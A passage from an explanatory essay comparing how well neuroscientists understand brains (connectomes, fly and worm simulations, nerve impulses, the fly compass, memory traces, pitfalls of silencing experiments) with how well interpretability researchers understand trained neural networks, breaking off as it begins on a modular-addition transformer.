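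Her main example is the motor cortex, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. Engineers who want a paralyzed person to move a robotic arm have to work out the intended movement from the firing of neurons there. A method from 1986 assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction θₚ, and that its firing rate depends on the angle between this and the intended direction θ:

rate = b + k · cos(θ − θₚ)

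Here b is the neuron's average rate and k is how strongly direction affects it. The method adds up the neurons' preferred directions, giving each more weight the faster its neuron fires, and the sum gives the movement. It is easy to see that if neurons that prefer "left" fire faster, the sum shifts to the left. The method stayed in use for nearly three decades, although scientists now think it was wrong about the cosine and wrong to assume that the preferred directions are evenly spread. In live use, the brain compensated for the uneven spread. Later decoders became more accurate but harder to understand. Chirimuuta concludes from such cases that understanding doesn't require a literally true model, and that a deliberate simplification often provides more understanding.

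Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, think the worry is unfounded. They agree that artificial networks are difficult to understand, but deny that prediction and understanding trade off in any fundamental way. Chirimuuta's history does show the two diverging for a period, given the tools available then, but her point about skills and background leaves room for them to converge again. A neuroscientist who replaces a simple formula with a network also gets complete access to her model, something she never has with a brain. But what she finds in the network may not hold for the neurons, even if the network fits their recorded activity well, as the two XOR networks show.

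The orbit networks provide a small test of the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. Networks given 100 past positions predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately than those given two, and Liu and colleagues could still find the ellipse inside them. In this case the more accurate network was also intelligible, although the people interpreting it already knew about elliptical orbits, which were discovered four hundred years ago.

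## Complete wiring diagrams and what they leave unexplained

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can look up which units connect and how strongly. Neuroscientists have to work for years to get even part of this information for an animal. They produce a connectome, which is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system or part of one, and the connections between them. They have complete connectomes for a small worm and nearly complete ones for the fruit fly, but only fragments for mice and humans.

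### How researchers make a connectome

Researchers can map a brain's wiring only after death. They fix the brain's structure with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice. They use an electron microscope because the gap at a synapse is only 10 to 20 nanometers wide, compared with about 80,000 for a human hair. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from one slice to the next. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a tracing program that starts from a single pixel and finds all the other pixels that belong to the same object. Such programs sometimes split one neuron or merge several, so people proofread the result and correct these mistakes.

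Mapping a nervous system is slow even with programs that trace the neurons. For the latest fly map, of a male, researchers cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a thin layer. Seven microscopes ran for a year, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The human labor was equivalent to 44 years, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The tracing programs are themselves neural networks. Biologists rely on them without being able to explain fully how they work, but check their output against the images.

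The finished map records the shape of each neuron, the location of its synapses and the neurons they join. The number of synapses between two cells roughly indicates how strong their connection is. Software can also predict from the images which neurotransmitter, or chemical messenger, a neuron releases. This is a clue to whether the neuron excites or inhibits the cells it connects to.

| Map | Published | Neurons | Synaptic connections |
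| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | About 5,000, plus direct electrical contacts |
| Female fly, brain | 2024 | About 140,000 | More than 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimeter of visual cortex | 2025 | About 120,000 | 523 million |
| Female fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | About 160,000 | Roughly 100 million |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | About 125 million |

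The worm is about a millimeter long. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), mapping its neurons took 15 years, and the mappers traced them with colored pens on printed images. The map combined data from five animals, which matters because as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ from one worm to another.

The mouse map is much less complete than the fly maps. It covers about 0.2 percent of the brain. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Many of the fibers in the cube come from cells outside it, so nobody can trace them to their source. The map can show how cells connect within a patch of cortex, but it can't support a simulation of a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues classify attempts to simulate mouse brains as proofs of concept.

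### What the fly maps have explained

Some findings come directly from the wiring. According to the MRC LMB account, just under 5 percent of the neurons in the male fly's brain are absent in females or take a different form there. These few neurons make so many connections that 12 percent of the male brain's neurons show wiring differences. They cluster in regions associated with decisions, while sensory and motor neurons are mostly the same in both sexes. This helps explain how males and females can respond differently to the same stimulus.

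The female brain-and-cord map bears on an old dispute about whether a central controller in the brain selects an animal's actions. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) estimated how strongly each neuron could influence every other. It simulated a steady signal entering one neuron and spreading along the map, with each connection weighted by its share of the receiving cell's synapses. For neurons that drive muscles and organs, the strongest influences generally came from sensors in the same part of the body. The map also has 1,316 neurons running down from the brain, more than the 1,031 that drive muscles and organs. A brain that issued only a few simple commands would hardly need so many. However, the researchers had identified the cells on both sides of only 18 percent of the synapses, and the paper calls its influence scores "no substitute for experiments".

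To predict activity, modelers have to supply what the map lacks. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Lappalainen and coworkers did this for the fly's visual system in 2024. The wiring determined which of about 45,000 model neurons could connect, but not the strength of individual synapses. The modelers assumed that the circuit detects motion, and trained the model on film clips until it estimated motion well. Its cells then showed properties that biologists had measured in real flies, such as a preference for movement in one direction. The results got worse when the modelers scrambled the wiring or the signs of the connections, so the connectome contributed to them. But the method also needs a good guess about what the circuit computes, which is the top of Marr's levels. Biologists have such a guess for motion vision but lack one for much of the brain.

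Shiu and coworkers assumed less about function and covered nearly the whole brain. In their 2024 model of more than 127,000 neurons, each cell adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of a connection is

w = s · n · W

where n is the number of synapses, s is +1 or −1 depending on the neurotransmitter, and W is the same number everywhere. The modelers fitted only W. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The model then agreed with experiments on 91 percent of 164 predictions, and it revealed that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

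That is an impressive result for one fitted number, and it meets two of the tests of understanding from the previous section, predicting responses to new inputs and to interventions. The predictions mainly concern feeding and antenna cleaning, two circuits that biologists already knew well. The model also treats every neuron as silent until something stimulates it, which is not how a living brain behaves. (Shiu is a co-author of the report that recounts the result.)

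In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain of this general kind to a simulated body, which walks and grooms its antennae. The simulated fly cannot form memories because the brain model has no rules for changing its connections. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives the simulation's "behavior accuracy" as 91%, but Shiu's model, which had no body, has the same score, so the figure probably does not describe the walking fly.

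After the male map came out in September, people posted videos of fly brains apparently playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the source code and found that most demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber video said that the system was overtrained on one track and failed on others. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. Including a connectome in a program doesn't show that the connectome produces the program's behavior.

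### What a connectome leaves out

The two XOR networks from the previous section have the same wiring diagram, so a map without signs would not show which one counts and which one compares. Their six connections allow 64 combinations of signs. A map with signs and strengths would still omit the thresholds. In network A, h₁ and h₂ receive identical connections and differ only in their thresholds. If both thresholds were 0.5, the two units would always fire together and the output unit would never fire.

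Real connectomes have gaps of the same kind, and some others:

- Signs and strengths. The neurotransmitter is an imperfect guide to the sign, since some neurons release both exciting and inhibiting chemicals. Synapse counts are only a proxy for strength.
- Signals outside synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, small signaling molecules that drift to other cells. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them.
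- The state of each cell. Electron microscopy reveals little about the ion channels and receptors that determine when a cell fires, and nothing about what the cell was doing while the animal lived.
- Changes through learning. A connectome shows one animal at one moment. Researchers can add other evidence, as a team did in 2026 when it combined a map of part of an electric fish's hindbrain with other data to model how the fish learns.

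Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much these gaps matter in the worm. They activated neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. They then used the connectome to simulate the same stimulations. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more, but over all pairs the predictions had an R² below zero, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

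The researchers then let a computer choose the best signs and strengths for the connections on the map, which improved the fit, but it stayed poor. The fit was somewhat better, though still poor, in mutant worms that cannot release certain signals outside synapses. For example, stimulating a neuron called RID activated three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection, but the response weakened or disappeared in the mutants. Some of the disagreement may come from the simulation's assumptions about timing, and the genetically altered worms were less active than normal ones. But the researchers also found many directly connected pairs in which stimulating one cell reliably produced no response in the other, and that finding doesn't depend on a simulation.

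### Missing data in the simulated worm

People who doubt that anyone will soon build a mind often cite the worm. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the example of OpenWorm, a project that volunteers and scientists began in 2011 to simulate the animal. After a decade of work on 302 mapped neurons, the simulated worms could not crawl or eat. The paper's explanation is that "something's missing on the algorithm side".

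The paper assumes that OpenWorm had nearly all the data it needed, including records of the worm's entire sensory state, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe several gaps. No large dataset covers the activity of even 90 percent of the worm's neurons. OpenWorm's builders had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and estimated others from related channels in other species. Their simulated neurons sent signals to the body but received none back. Zanichelli and colleagues say the simulation manages basic locomotion but not the full range of a worm's behavior.

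In 2024 another team introduced BAAIWorm, a model with 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles that sends information both ways between brain and body. It follows chemical cues in a zigzag, as a real worm does. Its builders used an optimization procedure to choose synaptic properties that reproduced recorded brain activity. This suggests that missing numbers were a large part of the problem, since the builders made progress by estimating them without discovering the worm's algorithm. Other things may be missing too. BAAIWorm has fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only one main behavior, and current models still omit known signals. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026), for example, acknowledges that its model has no signaling outside synapses.

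We therefore can't learn from the worm how hard a nervous system is to understand once all the data are available. A researcher who fails to explain the worm's nervous system might lack the right idea, or might not know whether one important connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

### What a researcher can see in a network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares an artificial network's weights to a compiled program, the machine code that a computer runs. Like that code, the weights are complete and exact, but a person has to reverse engineer them to find out how the network works.

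In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave six reasons why he thought his job was easier than a neuroscientist's. He mainly had image-recognition networks in mind. Most of the reasons still hold for the largest language models, but only for people who have the weights.

| Advantage on Olah's list | With a large model's weights | Through a company's interface |
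| --- | --- | --- |
| Record every unit's response to any number of inputs | Yes, at a cost | No |
| Read every connection and its weight | Yes | No |
| Study few distinct units, because many share weights | Only partly | No |
| Build an input from scratch that activates a chosen unit | Harder with text | No |
| Silence units, force them on or edit connections | Yes | No |
| Study exactly the same system as colleagues | Yes, if they have the weights too | Only while the company keeps the model available and unchanged |

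Recording everything a large model does takes a lot of storage. A model with 100 layers that stores 10,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces two megabytes of activations for every token, or piece of text. A million tokens, the length of several novels, would fill two terabytes. Researchers can therefore record any activations they choose, but not everything a model does for millions of users. They can also repeat any run more exactly than neuroscientists can reset a brain, although parallel chips can introduce tiny rounding differences unless the software prevents them.

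Shared weights helped more in image networks, where the same detector scans every part of a picture. Olah estimated that the early stages of one such network had only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain, so a team could study every unit. Language models also apply the same weights at each position in a text, but OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 4.7 million distinct units of the most commonly studied type, too many for any team to examine by hand.

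Olah's method for finding what a unit responds to also works less well on text. With images, researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels in small steps, keeping the changes that activate the unit more. If a complete dog's head appears, the unit probably responds to the whole head, not just an ear. One word cannot be changed into another in small steps. Researchers can search for activating phrases or collect examples of real text, as Transluce did in its work on 9.11 and 9.9, but then they are more likely to mistake something that accompanies the cause for the cause.

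In a transformer, the influence of one word on another depends on the rest of the text, because the network calculates it afresh for each input. Even a complete set of weights is therefore not a fixed table of influences. A researcher who has every weight can find the influences for any sentence, but only by running the model on it.

A biologist with a microscope can learn more about the inside of a fly than a paying customer can learn about the inside of a closed chatbot. The company that owns the chatbot chose that limit and could remove it by publishing the model's weights.

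Olah considered it a bonus that network experiments spare him from deciding whether the results justify an animal's suffering. He thought it worth asking whether networks might themselves deserve moral consideration at some point.

### What this does to the likeness and transfer arguments

The fact that brains and neural networks are both unexplained is weak evidence that they work alike, as it was for the two sealed boxes. The evidence is even weaker because nobody has measured most of the brain's connection strengths and cell states, so the brain would probably be unexplained today whatever its mechanism was.

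The transfer argument still has some force because a complete set of measurements would not by itself explain a brain. Suppose neuroscientists filled every gap in the worm's map and built what Zanichelli and colleagues call an emulation, a model that reproduces a brain's behavior through the same internal causes. They could pause it, rerun it and silence any cell. Like interpretability researchers today, they could predict the system's behavior by running it but might still be unable to summarize how it works.

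People who use the transfer argument can't count the long failure to simulate the worm as further support, because missing data may explain it. The fly also weakens the assumption that a brain must be harder to explain because it is messier. Researchers sort the male fly's 166,700 neurons into 11,710 types, or about 14 neurons per type, and its visual system repeats similar circuits in hundreds of columns. This gives biologists some of the benefit that Olah got from shared weights. They can also trace many neurons to an eye, a leg or a muscle, and so learn what the cells are for. Researchers have no such clues for units deep inside a language model, so a fly could turn out to be easier to explain than a model with the same number of units, even though they have far better access to the model.

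## What recordings and interventions have shown about brains

A wiring diagram doesn't show what the cells were doing while the animal was alive. Neuroscientists learn that by recording from living brains and by intervening in them, silencing or stimulating chosen cells to see what changes. They have used these methods to explain some of what brains do almost completely and some of it partly, but they have explained very little about how cells carry out language and reasoning. The claim that nobody knows how the brain works is therefore true of only some abilities.

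### The nerve impulse

The spike that a neuron sends down its output fiber is probably the best-explained event in the brain. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked it out in 1952 using a squid nerve fiber thick enough for them to slide a wire inside.

There is more sodium outside a nerve fiber than inside, and more potassium inside than outside. At rest, the inside is about 65 millivolts more negative than the outside. Sodium and potassium ions carry a positive charge, so the voltage changes when they cross the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley used a circuit to hold the voltage at a level they chose, and measured the current that flowed. They then replaced most of the sodium in the surrounding seawater and measured again. By comparing the two measurements, they worked out how much of the current sodium carried and how much potassium carried.

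Their model has four variables. V is the voltage, and m, h and n are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how open the membrane is to each ion:

C · dV/dt = I − gNa · m³h · (V − ENa) − gK · n⁴ · (V − EK) − gL · (V − EL)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is any current from outside. The three values of g are the greatest possible conductances for sodium, for potassium and for a small leak. Each E is the voltage at which that flow stops, about +50 millivolts for sodium and −77 for potassium. The numbers m, h and n each follow an equation of the same form, here for n:

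dn/dt = α(V) · (1 − n) − β(V) · n

The rates α and β depend only on the voltage, and differ for m, h and n. A spike then unfolds as follows:

- A small push raises V, and m rises within a fraction of a millisecond. Because the equation cubes m, an increase from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the membrane a thousand times more open to sodium.
- Sodium rushes in and raises V further, which raises m further. This runaway process is why a spike is all or nothing.
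- The slower variables catch up. As h falls, it shuts off the sodium, and as n rises, it lets potassium out, so V drops below its resting level.
- Until h and n return to their resting values, the fiber is hard to excite again.

Hodgkin and Huxley took all the constants in their equations from nerve fibers held at fixed voltages, so the data contained no spikes. Huxley solved the equations on a hand-cranked calculator and got a spike of the right shape that traveled at 18.8 meters per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2. Later interventions agreed with the model. Pufferfish poison blocks the sodium channels and abolishes spikes, and dentists' local anesthetics work in much the same way.

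Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations did not prove their picture of the membrane. Others later confirmed it by recording from single channels, and the potassium channel turned out to have four matching parts, which fits the fourth power of n in the equations. The explanation is also limited to Marr's implementation level, because it covers how a neuron fires but not what the firing is for.

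### The fly's compass

In a small part of the fly's brain, researchers do know what the firing is for, and also by what procedure the cells do their job. The theory came from work on rats, which have cells that each fire when the head points in a particular direction. In the 1990s theorists asked how a group of such cells could keep track of a heading when the animal can't see any landmarks. The animal has to add up its turns:

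heading now = heading at the start + sum of (turning speed × time)

Theorists proposed a ring of cells, each standing for one direction. Cells close together on the ring excite each other, and every cell inhibits the ring as a whole. As a result, only one patch of activity can survive, and it sustains itself without any input. To move the patch, they added two more sets of cells. One set is active when the animal turns left and the other when it turns right, and each passes activity back to the ring one step to the side. The faster the animal turns, the faster the patch moves.

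This theory makes predictions that could easily have failed. There should never be two lasting patches at once. The patch should persist in the dark and still follow the animal's turns, although small errors will add up. For example, if the system underestimates every turn by 5 percent, it will be off by 18 degrees after one full rotation. A patch that an experimenter creates elsewhere should replace the old one.

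Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman tested the first of these predictions in 2015. They had flies walk on a floating ball while a microscope recorded a fluorescent signal from active neurons. In a doughnut-shaped structure near the center of the brain, they saw a single patch of activity that moved around it as the fly turned. The patch persisted in darkness but drifted slowly away from the fly's true heading. The cells also form a physical ring, which the theory had not required.

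In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and coworkers used light to activate cells at a different place on the ring. The original patch disappeared, and the artificial one persisted after the light went off and then moved much as a natural one would. If the ring only displayed a heading computed by another region, the patch should have gone back to its old position. In the same year Jonathan Green and coworkers found the two sets of shifting cells. Stimulating the cells moved the patch in the predicted direction, and blocking them stopped the ring from tracking the heading properly in the dark. The connectome later confirmed the sideways connections.

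Of the cases here, this one does best on the five tests of understanding. Researchers can predict how the system responds to turns and to interventions, and they can explain its principle in a paragraph. Theorists also designed the circuit by hand about twenty years before anyone saw it in a fly. But the circuit is small and has one function, and it represents a single angle that an experimenter can measure from outside.

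### Cells that respond to tilted lines

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex of anesthetized cats. They projected spots onto a screen and got little response until the edge of a glass slide cast a moving shadow and a cell fired vigorously. The cell was responding to a line at a particular angle. Each cell has a receptive field, the part of the visual scene in which a stimulus affects its firing. In many cells in this area, the field is divided into long, parallel strips. The cell responds to light in some strips and to dark in others, so a line excites it most when the line lies along the strips.

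Cells in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, have round receptive fields and respond almost equally to bars at any angle. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a cortical cell gets its preference for a particular angle by adding up input from thalamic cells whose fields lie in a row. Suppose four such fields form a vertical column, each thalamic cell contributes 1 when light covers the center of its field, and the cortical cell fires if the sum exceeds 2.5. The cortical cell then fires for a vertical bar that covers all four centers, but not for a horizontal bar, which covers only one.

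One threshold unit is enough for this, but the idea was hard to confirm because cortical cells also receive a lot of input from each other. According to a rival theory, the cortical cells create the preference among themselves. In 1995 Clay Reid and Jose-Manuel Alonso recorded from thalamic and cortical cells at the same time and found connections mostly between cells whose fields overlapped and responded to the same kind of stimulus, light or dark. In 1996 David Ferster and coworkers cooled the cortex until its cells had largely stopped firing, while recording from inside one of them. The remaining thalamic input still favored the cell's usual angle. The preference therefore doesn't depend on the other cortical cells, although they strengthen the response.

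Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at New York University, explains in The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* that it is harder to find a simple feature that accounts for a cell's responses in the later stages of the visual pathway. Researchers know of areas that respond more to faces than to other objects, but they can't write down what a cell there adds up the way Hubel and Wiesel could for a cell that responds to lines.

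### Memory traces in mice

Neuroscientists can switch a memory on in a mouse without knowing how the brain stores it. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and coworkers at MIT gave mice a gene that made recently active neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, sensitive to light. A drug in the food kept the gene off. The researchers withdrew the drug and gave the mice electric shocks in a box, which labeled the cells that were active at the time. Later they put the mice in a different, harmless box and shone light into the hippocampus through an optical fiber. The mice froze, a sign of fear. Light did not make mice freeze if the labeled cells had been active in a box where nothing bad happened, so the stimulation was not frightening in itself.

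A year later the same laboratory created a false memory. The researchers labeled the cells that were active while mice were in a safe box, then reactivated those cells while the mice received shocks somewhere else. When the mice returned to the safe box, they froze. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) mentions other experiments in which researchers selectively erased memories or artificially linked them.

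The mouse experiments establish that particular groups of cells can call up a particular memory, and the erasure experiments make it more likely that the memory is stored in or near those cells. But researchers can trigger a memory this way without learning how the brain stores its content. Nobody has looked at a set of labeled cells and worked out from them what the box was like.

Other interventions narrow down how the brain could store a memory. When surgeons cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation, the brain's electrical activity stops, but the patient keeps old memories. This rules out continuous firing as the means of long-term storage. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if given during training or soon afterward, but have no effect on recall if given six or more days after training. So the brain needs new proteins to form a memory, and then something more stable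 stores it.

Most neuroscientists think the stable basis of memory is the pattern and strength of synapses. *What is memory?*, a 2016 review by Poo and colleagues, declared a clear consensus that specific groups of synapses store the memory trace. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses, but that the evidence was still not conclusive.

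In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors surveyed neuroscientists to test the claim of consensus. The 312 participants included 33 specialists in memory traces and 279 people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Of the participants, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. That is a large majority, but smaller than we would expect if the matter were settled.

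The agreement also weakened when the questions became more specific:

- Could someone in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain that showed every molecule? Of the participants, 45.6 percent agreed and 32.1 percent disagreed.
- What else might be needed? The most common answer, from 46.5 percent, was a record of the changing activity of the neurons.
- How likely is it that a perfectly preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories? The median answer was 41 percent, but few people were actually near the middle. The answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent.

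A majority also thought that reading a memory would require measuring at least some individual molecules. This is hard to reconcile with the majority view that molecular details are secondary, unless the molecules matter only as a measure of synapse strength. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare memory research with genetics, where researchers agree that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein. Memory researchers agree that synapses are crucial, but they have not agreed on what the equivalent of the three letters is.

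The survey measures opinion, and only 12.1 percent of the specialists and 7.3 percent of the conference group responded. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of decoding memories from a preserved brain was lower, 30 percent against 50, but there were so few of them that the difference could be accidental. Participants also tended to assume that their colleagues' estimates were close to their own, which may be how researchers come to believe their field has a consensus when it doesn't.

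### How silencing a region can mislead

Much of the evidence above comes from interventions, but silencing a region can stop an animal from doing something even if that region doesn't perform the computation. For example, suppose a threshold unit receives a signal x, which is 0 or 1, and a constant input of 1 from another region, and fires if the total exceeds 1.5. It fires exactly when x is 1. If someone silences the other region, the total never exceeds 1 and the unit never fires, although the constant input carried no information about x. If the unit's threshold then drops to 0.5, it again fires exactly when x is 1, even though the other region is still silent.

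A male zebra finch learns one courtship song and repeats it almost unchanged for life. Singing it requires a brain region called HVC, which receives input from a smaller region called Nif. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, injected Nif with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The birds still sang, typically within 20 minutes, but they sounded like young birds babbling. When the researchers injected the same dose slightly above Nif and closer to HVC, the song stayed normal, so the drug leaking into HVC did not explain the degraded song.

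The researchers had already destroyed Nif in other birds. When those birds started singing again, two days after the surgery, their songs were much the same as before.

To see what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain with an electric current while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped at once, and the first songs were often distorted. Background activity recovered over some hours, and by the second day the song was reliably normal. In a computer model of HVC, neurons that lost input from Nif lowered their firing thresholds and could again pass activity along to the end of the song. The researchers could not rule out other explanations for the recovery.

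Together, the silencing and lesion results indicate that HVC normally relies on a certain level of input from Nif but contains the pattern of the song itself. Otchy and his co-authors call such an input "permissive", as opposed to "instructive". The silencing result alone would suggest that Nif supplies part of the adult song, and the lesion result alone would suggest that Nif has no effect on adult singing, but each result rules out the interpretation suggested by the other.

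The experiment included rats because they can be kept from practicing, which made it possible to test whether the brain had relearned the skill through practice after the damage. Five rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex ruined their performance, but rats with a destroyed motor cortex performed as well as before when researchers first tested them 5 to 10 days later, without any practice. One rat underwent both procedures and showed the same contrast.

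For *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) destroyed Nif and three other regions in the same birds, including two more that send input to HVC, and the song still recovered quickly. When they briefly stimulated HVC, the song broke off in about 87 percent of trials, and the bird often started again from the beginning. These results are good evidence that HVC generates the sequence.

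They also found that electrical stimulation in an earlier experiment seems to have interrupted the song by startling the birds. That experiment had stimulated an area in the thalamus and interrupted the song between syllables, which suggested that signals from the thalamus make HVC move on to the next syllable. But stimulating only the thalamic cells that project to HVC did not interrupt the song. Stimulating the wider area did, and it also made the birds blink and stop moving, even when they weren't singing.

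An intervention can also make an important region look unimportant. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to remember a planned movement briefly before making it. During the wait, activity in the premotor cortex, a region that prepares movements, predicts which movement will follow. When the researchers silenced this region in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to what it would have been without the silencing. That result alone could lead someone to conclude that the plan is stored elsewhere and that the premotor cortex only receives a copy.

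But when they silenced both hemispheres, the activity that distinguished one plan from the other did not come back. So, at least under the conditions of the experiment, no store outside the premotor cortex could restore it. The hemispheres had been correcting each other, although each could hold a plan alone after the researchers cut the fibers between them. Similarly, according to *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, permanent damage to either of two regions that control eye movements in monkeys causes only a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one.

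Interventions are still useful, since in both the finches and the mice, researchers found the mistake by intervening again in a different way. But a single silencing experiment is weak evidence about what a region does, and much of what neuroscientists have believed about particular regions rests on such experiments.

### A simple decision across the whole brain

Until recently, researchers also tended to record only where they expected to find something. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, avoided this by placing probes on a grid. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, sometimes very faintly, and the mouse earned water by turning a small wheel to bring the patch to the center. The laboratories inserted probes 699 times and recorded from 279 brain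 areas.

The headline figure of 621,733 neurons is a count of recorded units, many of which mix the signals of several cells. After strict quality checks, 75,708 well-isolated neurons remained, or about one for every thousand neurons in a mouse brain. These came from many mice.

The signal from the patch reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, as textbooks describe. It appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after about 100 to 120 milliseconds. Only 0.5 percent of neurons responded differently to left and right patches once the researchers controlled for other factors. About 4 percent reflected the mouse's choice before it moved, and these neurons were spread across the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Activity related to the reward, or to licking it up, was present almost everywhere in the brain.

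The patch was also more likely to appear on one side for a while, and the favored side then switched without warning. When no patch was visible, the mice still chose correctly on 58.7 percent of trials, because they had noticed which side was currently favored. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, looked for this expectation in the recordings and found it in 20 to 30 percent of regions. Some of these were early visual areas, which are among the first to process an image, so the finding counts against the view that the brain adds expectations only at the moment of decision.

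Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems serve a given behavior. The recordings do rule out the idea that information about the choice is confined to a few places, but they don't establish that all the places with this information contribute to the choice. Nif, for example, was connected to the song system, yet adult finches could sing without it. Meshulam's team acknowledge that they can't tell what each system contributes. They also report that they could explain only a limited part of the variation in single neurons, and that most of the brain's activity did not follow the task. Some of that activity probably relates to fidgeting and other movements. In this sense, a mouse's left-or-right decision is still largely unexplained, even in one of the best-recorded experiments anyone has done.

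### Language, reasoning and a general theory

Researchers can't do most of these experiments on human language. They can map a cat's visual cortex in detail, but a cat has no language regions to map, according to an article in The Transmitter. They have to rely on brain scans, which average over very many cells, and on electrodes that surgeons implant in people with epilepsy. From scans and patients with brain damage, they know roughly which areas matter for language. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, says in the same article that the past twenty years of research have shown that language and thought are separate in the brain. But she also recalls telling students, six or seven years earlier, that how a bunch of neurons could hold the meaning of a sentence was a mystery beyond the cutting edge.

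No one can yet explain how a person understands a sentence or works through an argument in the way that researchers can explain the fly's compass. Such an explanation would include what the cells represent, how they combine that information, and what would go wrong if a particular group stopped firing. People who say that nobody knows how the brain works are right on this point.

Some neuroscientists think the problem is deeper than a list of unexplained abilities. In March 2023 Lindsay told a workshop that, in her opinion, her field was "not delivering" after more than a hundred years. She had expected neuroscientists to be able to help people who built artificial neural systems. Neuroscience has no general theory of the brain that plays the role evolution plays in biology. One candidate is the idea that the whole brain combines expectations with evidence according to the rules of probability.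 Findling's results are consistent with a version of that idea but don't establish it, because other kinds of system could also spread information about what is likely to happen next.

In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni thinks that pessimists about understanding the brain confuse what one person can grasp with what everybody knows together. If neuroscientists now know a thousandth of all there is to know about the brain, their knowledge would have to grow by only 3.5 percent a year for them to know everything in 200 years. Yet Yarkoni would bet that a neuroscientist in 2118 will still laugh when asked whether she understands the brain, because no one person could grasp it all.

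Yarkoni's main example is the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do. Most researchers who study it say its function is unknown. He replies that they know quite well what accompanies its activity, such as remembering, planning and worrying. They want a single function that explains all of these, but he thinks there probably isn't one, just as no single cause explains why people who are good at one mental test tend to be good at others.

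This warning is sensible for some questions, and it is a reason not to judge how much neuroscientists know by their modesty, such as that of the twelve whom the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre asked. It applies less well to memory. Neuroscientists together can't yet answer the definite question of whether the brain stores a memory in the strengths of its synapses, in the molecules inside its cells or in both. Another definite question they can't yet answer is what the cells do when a person understands a sentence.

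Lindsay and others suggested in 2019 that researchers should explain brain function through the brain's architecture and learning rules rather than the fine details of its biology. Lillicrap and Kording similarly advised studying how the brain learns. Such a theory might be general and still leave most circuits to be worked out one at a time. Physiologists worked out how the heart pumps and how the kidney filters without a general theory of organs.

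## What reverse engineering has found inside trained networks

Researchers have worked out how a few small artificial networks do their tasks, about as completely as neuroscientists have worked out the fly's compass. They can also partly explain how large language models arrive at particular answers. So the claim that nobody understands neural networks is true for some networks and tasks but false for others, and the same is true of the claim that nobody understands brains.

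### A network that adds by turning angles

On a 12-hour clock, six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers, dividing by 12 and keeping only the remainder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out the procedure it had learned.

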